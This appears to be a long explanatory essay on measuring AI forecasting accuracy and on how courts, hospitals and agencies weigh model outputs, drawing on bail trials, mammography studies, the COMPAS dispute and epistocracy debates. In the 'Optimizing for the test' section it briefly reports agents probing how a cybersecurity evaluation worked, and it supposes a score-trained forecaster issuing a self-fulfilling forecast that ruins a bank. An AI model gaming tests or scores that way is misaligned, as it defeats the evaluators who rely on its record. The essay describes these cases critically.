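Suppose an AI system warns managers that their hospital has an 80% chance of running out of beds. They open another ward, and the hospital has enough beds. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, which is very poor, although the warning may have prevented the shortage. Researchers call this performative prediction, because the forecast affects the event it is about.

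A forecast can also make itself come true, and the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Suppose depositors watch an official forecast of whether their bank will fail. If it says 10%, most of them leave their money in the bank, and it has a 10% chance of failing. If it says 99%, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. But the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 for the first and about 0.01 for the second, so a system trained only to improve its score would do better to forecast 99%, even though that would probably ruin the bank.

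The accuracy of an AI system's forecasts gets harder to measure as the system gains influence, because people who act on a forecast can change the outcome. If nobody reads the forecasts, their record measures only the system's skill, but once a forecast can start an investigation or move money, the record also depends on how people react. An institution could keep a random sample of forecasts secret until it knows the outcomes, but then nobody could act on the warnings in that sample.

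### Optimizing for the test

If a high score brings money or power, developers have a reason to raise the score without improving the forecasts. Some bot makers on Metaculus found that on questions with whole-number answers, they could score higher by putting all their probability on whole numbers. Human forecasters had to draw their forecasts on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus changed the format of those questions when it found out.

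A developer can get a misleadingly high score by testing many versions of a system and reporting only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 versions on 50 questions each, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets 45 or more right. The company could then truthfully report that version's score of at least 90% and leave out the other 19. An institution can prevent this by testing the chosen version again on new questions. It should also decide in advance how to score missing answers, which ForecastBench counts as forecasts of 50%.

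AI systems may also try to find out how a test works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents did this in a cybersecurity evaluation.

### What a usable accuracy claim specifies

"The system is 90% accurate" is too vague to justify any particular amount of influence. A state investment fund could make a more useful claim about its AI system, with invented figures here:

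> In 2023, version 2 of the system forecast whether each of 120 construction projects would finish within three months of its deadline. It made each forecast on the day the board approved the project. The system's Brier score was 0.15. The project managers scored 0.18 on the same projects, and forecasting the past on-time rate for every project would have scored 0.21. The 95% confidence interval for the system's lead over the managers is −0.01 to 0.07.

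The claim defines the task precisely enough for someone else to score it, including when the system made its forecasts. It also specifies that the board had approved the projects, which matters because the system might do worse on the kinds of projects the board usually rejects. It gives the period and the system's version, so the board can tell whether the record still applies after an update or a change in the economy. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) warns that past competence does not guarantee future reliability.

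The comparison shows how much the system improves on the fund's existing forecasts. The system's score of 0.15 would be much less impressive if the managers had scored 0.14. The confidence interval includes zero, so the fund can't yet be confident that the system is better than its managers. The fund could still test whether combining the system's forecasts with the managers' works better than using either alone.

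Even when a board has a reliable forecast that a project will be late, it needs more information to decide what to do. De Neufville (2026) argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

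## What happens when courts, hospitals and agencies give a model a say?

Courts, hospitals and child welfare agencies have been trying for years to use predictions well. Usually a model produces a score, which a judge, doctor or hotline worker sees before deciding. How much the score helps depends on how that person treats it, and people often ignore correct scores and sometimes follow wrong ones.

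### Replace your judgment or add to it?

Suppose a judge expects a defendant to return to court, but a risk score indicates otherwise. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two views of what the judge should do. Under preemption, the output of a more reliable system replaces the judge's own reasons. Under the total-evidence view, the judge weighs the output, perhaps very heavily, alongside those reasons.

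The argument for preemption is that following a more accurate system only some of the time reduces accuracy. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, an official is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 yes-or-no cases they will disagree on about 42, and the system will be right in 36 of those. An official who always follows the system gets 90 cases right, while one who overrides it in a random half of the disagreements gets 75. Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are correct, so the official has to be good at spotting the six cases where the system is wrong.

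The total-evidence view often leads to the same decision as preemption. In this example, the system's log-odds weight is 2.20 and the official's is 0.41, so an official who combined the two correctly would never override the system. The views differ only about confidence. A preemptionist is 90% sure of every answer, while someone who weighs all the evidence is 93% sure when the official and the system agree and 86% sure when they don't. That difference could matter to a court that requires high certainty before it detains anyone.

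Lange rejects preemption, partly because a system may lack information that its user has. Users who know its excellent record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Many systems also give no reasons of their own, so a doctor who abandons a diagnosis in favor of the system's has nothing left to check it against. Lange would have people defer to a system with a clear advantage except in four situations:

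1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In all other cases the user defers, as a preemptionist would, so the practical disagreement is mostly about the exceptions. The fourth exception is very broad, because a judge nearly always knows something that a risk score leaves out and could cite it to justify almost any override. Bail decisions offer some of the best evidence on whether such knowledge helps.

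### Bail: from simulation to trial

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial, and on what terms. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the best-known case that an algorithm could do this better. They trained one on records from New York City. To compare it with stricter judges, they started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm detain the riskiest until its release rate matched that of the stricter judges.

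Kleinberg and colleagues simulated an algorithm that made bail decisions in place of judges. It could cut crime by up to about 25% without detaining more people, or detain up to about 42% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" in the main analysis meant failing to appear in court. The researchers thought a key problem was that judges treated noise as signal. Real courts, however, have mostly given judges a score and left the decision to them.

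Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues tested how risk scores affect judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes their study as the first randomized trial of this question in a real court. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score the risks that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judges chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment.

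Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed interim data on 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Only the PSA favored cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge favored cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it slightly more often, but their decisions were no more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because more people who would have behaved well without cash bail would have had it imposed on them. Someone who thinks unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date should prefer the judges' own decisions to the PSA's. For new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 100, and the PSA was not clearly better at any of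 them.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were involved in new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't differ significantly either.

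Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well, since people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have misbehaved on a signature bond but not on bail. If so, even a perfect risk score could have done little good, because the decision it informed made little difference to crime or court attendance.

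A risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but not how bail would change that. Suppose one defendant has a 40% risk of missing court with or without bail, while bail would cut another's risk from 25% to 5%. The score ranks the first defendant higher, although bail helps only with the second. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose a way to account for outcomes both with and without bail, and apply it to a second PSA trial in four Utah counties.

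The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, while those in Dane County had been more lenient. Utah judges imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases without the PSA and 46.1% with it. Whether this was an improvement depended on the values Imai and colleagues assigned to the outcomes. The more harm they attributed to bail itself, the better the decisions made with the PSA looked.

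### When judges override

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined the decisions of judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had been seeing risk scores for about a decade. The judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 2024).

A judge who overrides the algorithm may disagree with it about who is dangerous, or may just want to release more or fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Because of the selective labels problem, they had to use similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges to estimate how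 detained defendants would have behaved.

Judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10%, who did better than the algorithm, had about as much experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often.

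The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in the following work periods. Extra information is therefore a poor justification for an override unless the judge has a record of using it well.

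The Dane County and mid-Atlantic studies compared different things, which explains much of why the first seems to support trusting judges and the second seems to support trusting the algorithm. In Dane County, among cases where judges didn't see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail in 36.5% and judges imposed it in 25.2%. A harsher rule will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks defendants by risk just as well. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by holding the release rate fixed, so they tested only whether judges chose the right people to release.

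The tools also differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its own and updated it several times, and its scores predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated algorithm. The PSA's scores seem to have been much less informative in Dane County. A court can't use either study to infer how much weight its own score deserves, but it could test the score's ranking of defendants and the threshold for recommending detention.

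The 90% figure also calls for caution because it assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law required. A judge who released a sole parent out of concern for the children might look unskilled by this measure. The result held across several definitions of misconduct and groups of defendants, so such motives are less likely to explain most of the gap.

### Taking a radiologist's place

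In many European breast screening programs, two radiologists examine every mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus discussion before anyone recalls the woman for more tests. A Swedish trial called MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms needed two radiologists.

The trial's software, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about a tenth of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This instruction created a presumption in the software's favor, although a radiologist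 still made the decision.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) presented the trial's final results in January 2026. The results cover nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez (2026) summarizes in *Augmentation or erosion?*

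| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The most important figure is the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings, because finding more cancers is less reassuring if screening still misses dangerous ones. The difference in that rate could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The upper end is just inside the 20% limit that the researchers had set in advance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would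 never have caused harm.

The trial can't show which part of the system helped most, because radiologists in the AI group got the risk scores, the marks and the recall instruction together. It does show that a hospital can give a model considerable influence over how it uses its radiologists without letting the model clear anyone alone. When a woman's scan got a low score, one radiologist read it instead of two.

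Software can also replace the second reader entirely. In another Swedish study, AI with one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. If the usual rules apply, the software can't recall a woman by itself, because a disagreement leads to a discussion. But if neither the software nor the radiologist flags anything, nobody looks again, so the software's most consequential mistakes are the cancers that the radiologist also misses.

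A third arrangement keeps both radiologists and adds the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which a high enough AI score sent a scan to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement is safer if the main worry is missed cancers, since the software can add scans to the discussion but can't remove any. However, it doesn't save the radiologists any reading time.

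A much larger British trial, of 700,000 women at 30 sites, will soon test whether software can replace the second reader of mammograms, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*.

### When experts use good predictions badly

Accurate predictions helped much less in an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. According to a summary by Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make the radiologists' decisions more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had the clinical history.

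Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes in combining the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated the two as independent, although both came largely from the same image. The radiologists took something like the total-evidence approach but got the weights wrong. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless training or better design can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

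This may help explain why MASAI went better. Its rules set in advance what would happen when a scan scored 10, so radiologists didn't have to decide how much attention each scan deserved. But the tasks and software differed too, and nobody has compared the two arrangements on the same scans.

Doctors can also trust AI too much. Sánchez reviews experiments in which radiologists became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In a trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in another study, after doctors had used AI routinely, their detection rate without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That study only compared the periods before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI was the cause, a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes may gradually make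 them worse at it.

### A hotline with faulty scores

The clearest evidence that staff can catch a model's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When workers at a child abuse hotline there decide whether to investigate a family, they consult a score from 1 to 20 that the county calculates from government records. For the highest scores, they investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

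For a time, a technical fault caused the system to display some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the scores it should have shown. They found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had other information, including what the caller had told them.

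This is good evidence for keeping people able to override a system that may break, but weaker evidence that they should override one that works, because a wrong score here meant one that differed from the score the model was meant to produce. The intended score could also be wrong about a child, and the comparison doesn't show how often workers would notice.

Some evidence suggests that hotline workers' overrides also reduced racial disparities. Judges' overrides have sometimes increased them, so an agency can't assume that human discretion will make decisions fairer.

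### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. An institution can therefore truthfully report that AI has improved its staff's decisions even when the AI would have done better without them.

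People and AI together tended to be more accurate than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decisions but did better when people and AI created something, such as a text or an image.

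Sánchez reaches a similar conclusion about medicine in a review published in October 2026. AI helped doctors detect things in images, but not with open-ended diagnosis. The evidence on diagnosis comes from one randomized trial, in which doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review is selective because one person chose the studies, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Today's models are more accurate, which by itself would widen the gap between how well AI performs alone and how well doctors perform with it.

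Human oversight can still help, despite these averages. The best bail judges improved on a good algorithm, and the Allegheny workers noticed a fault that a fully automatic system would have acted on. But an institution that keeps a person in charge to improve accuracy should check whether that person's overrides are usually right, because many people's overrides in these experiments were not.

### Formal and actual influence

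A model's formal influence is what the rules allow its output to do, while its actual influence is how much the output changes people's decisions. Agreement with a model can overstate its actual influence, because people might have made the same decisions without it. In Dane County, the decisions of judges who saw the PSA agreed with it 75.5% of the time, but so did 69.9% of decisions by judges who hadn't seen it. Only the difference of 5.6 percentage points is evidence that the PSA changed their decisions.

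Workers may almost always agree with a model whether it has little influence or a lot. Suppose hotline workers follow an advisory score in 98% of cases. If they would have made the same decision in 97% of cases without it, the score has hardly any influence. If they have stopped reading the files, the score determines almost every outcome, even though it is still officially advisory. An agency can tell these situations apart by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, or by asking workers to record a decision before they see it.

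The way a system presents its output can matter as much as the prediction. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges in Kentucky received recommendations in some cases but not others, and their decisions changed even when the predictions did not. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Her results are consistent with judges expecting less blame when they follow a recommendation, because a judge whose released defendant commits a crime can point out that the system recommended release. Whoever writes the recommendations can therefore gain influence without making the model more accurate.

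| Setting | Formal role of the output | Evidence of actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County | Recommendation | Agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Recommendation | Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the advice changed from release to detention |
| Bail in Kentucky | Recommendation | Lenient decisions rose by 30% to 40% in borderline cases |
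| Breast screening in MASAI | Determines the number of readers | About nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two |

Judges can also disregard a recommendation in many cases. From 2021 to 2023, New York City's pretrial assessment recommended unconditional release in 88% of cases, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. Judges followed that advice only about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025).

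A model's actual influence can change while the rules and its accuracy stay the same. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. In a large Texas county, a new risk assessment reduced pretrial detention by 8.5%, but the effect lasted no more than two months.

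A model improves decisions only if it changes some of them and more of those changes are right than wrong. Suppose the PSA changed 5.6% of decisions in Dane County, and 60% of those changes were correct. Accuracy would rise by 5.6 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 1.1 percentage points, which the trial could easily have missed. A model that changed 40% of decisions would raise accuracy by 8 points with the same success rate, but lower it by 8 points if only 40% of its changes were correct.

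## Does the demographic objection to epistocracy apply to AI systems?

A model can make an institution's decisions more accurate on average but worse for some of the people they affect. Critics of epistocracy raise a similar worry, the demographic objection, about giving competent voters more power. According to the accuracy version, people selected for competence may share biases that cancel out its benefits. According to the fairness version, shifting power from some social groups to others is unjust or harms the groups that lose it.

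### Why knowing more may not mean voting better

David Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), raised the accuracy version of the demographic objection against Mill's plural voting. He accepts that a well-educated population will tend to rule more wisely, but he thinks one can reasonably deny that a country would be better governed if its educated citizens had extra votes. If the people who seek education are more racist than others, even after they receive it, their racism could cancel out the benefits of what they learned. Estlund assumes that everyone means well and that race, class and gender bias people's judgment anyway, so the objection doesn't depend on selfishness.

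One could try to answer the demographic objection by adjusting vote weights until educated voters match the population by race, class and gender. In later work, Estlund replied that education might still correlate with some damaging trait that nobody has thought to measure.

Ingham and Wiens turned this worry into a general argument in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021). Statins reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because their high risk led them to take statins. Knowledge could work the same way if whatever leads people to become informed also leads them to vote badly. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most people have little reason to study the candidates. Many of those who study them anyway may be partisans who enjoy collecting evidence for what they already believe.

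Suppose half of all voters are partisans, and that knowing the candidates' positions makes anyone 10 percentage points more likely to choose the better candidate. A test of this knowledge might have the following results, with invented figures:

| | Share who pass the test | Right if they fail | Right if they pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisans | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 20% | 60% | 70% |

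Voters who pass are right 54% of the time on average, compared with 56% for voters who fail. The test measures something that improves everyone's vote, but partisans are also more likely to pass, and the test doesn't detect partisanship.

Ingham and Wiens argue that nobody knows whether informed voters are worse at choosing candidates, because finding out would require agreement about which candidates were better. They conclude that we have no reason to expect better decisions if only people who pass a test can vote. They exempt many technical decisions, such as choosing between two bridge designs. Engineers differ from other people in many ways, but most of those differences probably don't affect which bridge they choose, and a panel can exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.

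### Objections that apply to democracy too

Brennan rejects both versions of the objection. According to Ingham and Wiens, he answers the version about accuracy by assuming that the bias would come mainly from self-interested voting and arguing that most people don't vote selfishly. This doesn't answer the worry about partisans, who may be sincere.

On fairness, Brennan points out that real electorates are skewed too, because advantaged people vote at higher rates even where voting is compulsory. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), he ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give advantaged voters. Two forms of epistocracy come first, followed by universal suffrage with compulsory voting and then with voluntary voting. The ranking is a good reply to anyone who thinks democracy avoids the problem, but it doesn't help people who want to weight votes by competence,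 because plural voting and restricted suffrage come last.

In the system Brennan ranks first, everyone votes, and the government then calculates what the public would have wanted if it had been fully informed. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) defends a similar proposal and shows how to do the calculation. The model estimates how knowledge affects preferences among people with the same demographic profile, then predicts how each person would have voted with a perfect score on a knowledge test. Applied to a British survey of 2,194 people, the model raised estimated support for remaining in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. Ingham and Wiens object that such a model can only adjust for traits the survey measured. If personality explains both why some people became informed and how they voted, the model's estimate of the effect of knowledge will include the effect of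 personality.

Gibbons (2025), in *Are there demographic objections to democracy?*, argues that the accuracy version of the objection also counts against democratic reforms. Less informed people have biases of their own, and a diverse electorate may be badly polarized. If we lived in an epistocracy, we would have no reason to expect universal suffrage to produce better decisions. The same doubt applies to giving young people more votes to protect the long-term future, or giving politicians more control over an independent central bank. Arguments from justice are unaffected, so the case for women's suffrage, for example, doesn't depend on showing that it improved decisions.

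Taken alone, this reasoning favors whatever system a country already has. An agency that already relied on an AI system could use the same reasoning to resist returning to human officials. Gibbons thinks such questions would be settled by evidence that giving power to a particular group, in a particular setting, improves decisions. Such evidence is rare for voters, but an institution can sometimes collect it for an AI system before giving the system any power.

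### Would an accurate AI system escape the objection?

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by AI, although he opposes such rule for a different reason. He defines "AI epistocracy" as rule by a system that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. The accuracy version of the demographic objection doesn't apply to a system that meets this definition, because the system's accuracy already reflects any biases it has.

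Ingham and Wiens considered a similar definition for voters, under which competent voters are those most likely to vote correctly. They replied that this turns epistocracy into an aspiration, because a real institution has to select people by something it can observe. The same reply applies to Donahue's definition, since an institution can't observe which AI system is most accurate and can only appoint the one with the best score.

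For some tasks, this difference hardly matters. A voter exam measures knowledge in the hope that knowledgeable people vote well, but a hurricane model's record measures how close its forecasts were to the storms' actual paths. If the score covers the decisions the system will make, and future cases resemble past ones, the institution doesn't need to know what biases the system picked up in training.

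The objection applies again when the score comes from the same biased source as the training data. Suppose an agency trains a model to imitate its caseworkers, who often reject valid claims from one ethnic group. If the agency then scores the model against the caseworkers' decisions, the model could get 100% by repeating all their mistakes.

Developers' choices can cause the kind of hidden selection that Ingham and Wiens describe. A model trained mostly on English text may get the best score on an English-language test but do badly on case files in Somali. An agency that chose the model for its score would unknowingly choose this weakness too. The model's owner can also change it after the test for commercial or political reasons. Donahue's claim therefore holds for a system that is more accurate on the decisions it makes, but a high test score doesn't prove that a system has this accuracy.

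### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a misleading target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems used to find patients who needed extra help. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the algorithm therefore gave them lower scores.

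The researchers found this by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Testing how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could not have revealed the problem, because a model can predict costs very well and still be poor at identifying who is sick. If a hospital had given the algorithm more influence as its cost predictions improved, it might have denied extra help to even more of the Black patients who needed it.

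### 92% accurate for whom?

A system can also score well on the right target and still fail a small group. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year, 500 of them from a small minority. Its officials are right 90% of the time for every group, while an AI system is right 92% of the time overall.

| | Claims | Officials' mistakes | System's mistakes | System's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
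| Majority | 9,500 | 950 | 600 | 93.7% |
| Minority | 500 | 50 | 200 | 60% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 92% |

If the system replaced the officials, the agency would make 200 fewer mistakes a year overall, but four times as many mistakes about the minority. In an ECPS interview, *AI May Transform Populism by Mobilizing Highly Skilled Workers*, the public administration scholar Jason Anastasopoulos warns of such "automated majoritarianism", in which a system handles average cases efficiently while minorities and unusual cases lose out.

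A single weight for the system would be wrong for both groups. Its overall accuracy gives it a log-odds weight of 2.44, but the correct weight is 2.70 on claims from the majority and only 0.41 on claims from the minority. An official's correct weight on minority claims is 2.20.

The agency could easily fail to notice, because a random test of 200 claims would include only about ten from the minority. If the system got six of the ten right, its true accuracy for the group could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

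### Group differences in current models

Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, found that language models' answers to health questions differed systematically with the patient's sex, age and ethnicity. They compared features of the language of the answers, though, so their results don't show that any group got less accurate advice.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave models identical symptoms and changed only the patient's age and gender. Some models treated women's cases as less urgent because they were more likely to diagnose women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a buildup of pressure around the brain. The condition is five to nine times as common in women as in men and mainly affects women of childbearing age. The gap disappeared when the patient was 65.

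The models were therefore using a real medical pattern, which makes this case harder to judge than simple prejudice. A diagnosis can be more likely for women and still be a bad reason to make a woman wait, if the same symptoms could mean something more dangerous. But the patients were invented, so the study can't be used to estimate how often the lower urgency would have been a mistake.

Overall averages can hide differences here too. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models on pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and name. GPT-4.1-Nano was close to even overall, but among Asian patients it rated the woman's case as less urgent 77 times for every 100 times it rated the man's as less urgent. DeepSeek-V3.1 more often rated the woman's case as less urgent. The gap was largest for patients aged 45 to 64, where this happened to women 2.9 times as often as to men. Both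 models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

The most recent study, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), found little sign of the expected bias. It gave models cases of acute pain that either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them with a name. Human doctors give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, but the few differences in the models' answers that remained after statistical correction favored Black patients. A hospital that used one of these models might therefore treat patients more equally than it does now.

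The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's identity. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. Some of this variation may come from differences in software and prompts, but a hospital would have to choose those too.

### The COMPAS dispute

Even with perfect data on every group, an institution may have to choose between two reasonable standards of fairness. This became clear in a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica analyzed its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as lower risk.

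Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both groups. Among defendants rated higher-risk in ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants reoffended. Both sides were broadly right on the facts. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, soon proved that the two standards usually conflict when groups reoffend at different rates.

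Suppose a court labels people as high or low risk, and two groups of 1,000 have these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 200 |
| High-risk label | 600, of whom 360 reoffend | 200, of whom 120 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 400, of whom 40 reoffend | 800, of whom 80 reoffend |
| False alarms among people who don't reoffend | 240 of 600 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| Misses among people who reoffend | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

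The labels are perfectly calibrated. In both groups, a high-risk label means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low-risk label means a 10% chance. Yet people in group A who would not reoffend are four times as likely to get a high-risk label as their counterparts in group B.

Suppose the court now requires group B's error rates for both groups. The high-risk label must then go to 240 of the 400 people in group A who reoffend and 60 of the 600 who don't. A high-risk label then means an 80% chance of reoffending in group A but still 60% in group B, so a judge who treats the labels as equivalent will misjudge one of the groups.

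The conflict follows from the arithmetic of the table. Let *p* be the share of a group who reoffend, *v* the share of people with high-risk labels who reoffend, and *s* the share of reoffenders who get a high-risk label. Then

$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times s$$

If *v* and *s* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false alarm rates must differ unless *v* is 1, which means there are no false alarms. Even then, people labelled low-risk can reoffend at the same rate in both groups only if the court also misses no reoffenders. The two standards are therefore compatible only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

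This applies to any set of yes-or-no predictions, including a judge's, so it gives no reason to prefer people to models. But it means a court can't choose between the standards by asking which model is more accurate. If a high-risk label leads to jail, unequal false alarm rates mean that people in one group are jailed by mistake more often. If the label leads to an offer of drug treatment, the people the model misses may be the greater concern. The measured rates may also be unfair if they are based on arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol.

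### Who gains power when a system does?

Part of any influence an AI system gains goes to the people who own or configure it, such as those who decide what a court's risk score predicts and where the cutoff for "high risk" lies. The fairness version of the objection can therefore apply to AI, even though a system has no race or class and doesn't profit from its decisions. *The Rise of the Sophocrats* (Calloni, 2026) uses "sophocracy" for an emerging form of rule based on control of the infrastructure that produces knowledge.

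How much this harms anyone depends on whose power the system replaces. Malcolm argues in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that universal suffrage protects people because governments must consider the interests of everyone who can vote or risk losing power. An AI system with votes in a legislature would weaken that protection, but one that replaced an unelected claims officer would not, at least directly, because claimants never voted on the officer's decisions. Brennan's comparison with real electorates also applies here, since judges, doctors and board members don't mirror the population either. A fair test is whether the system gives power to an even narrower group than the one that already has it.

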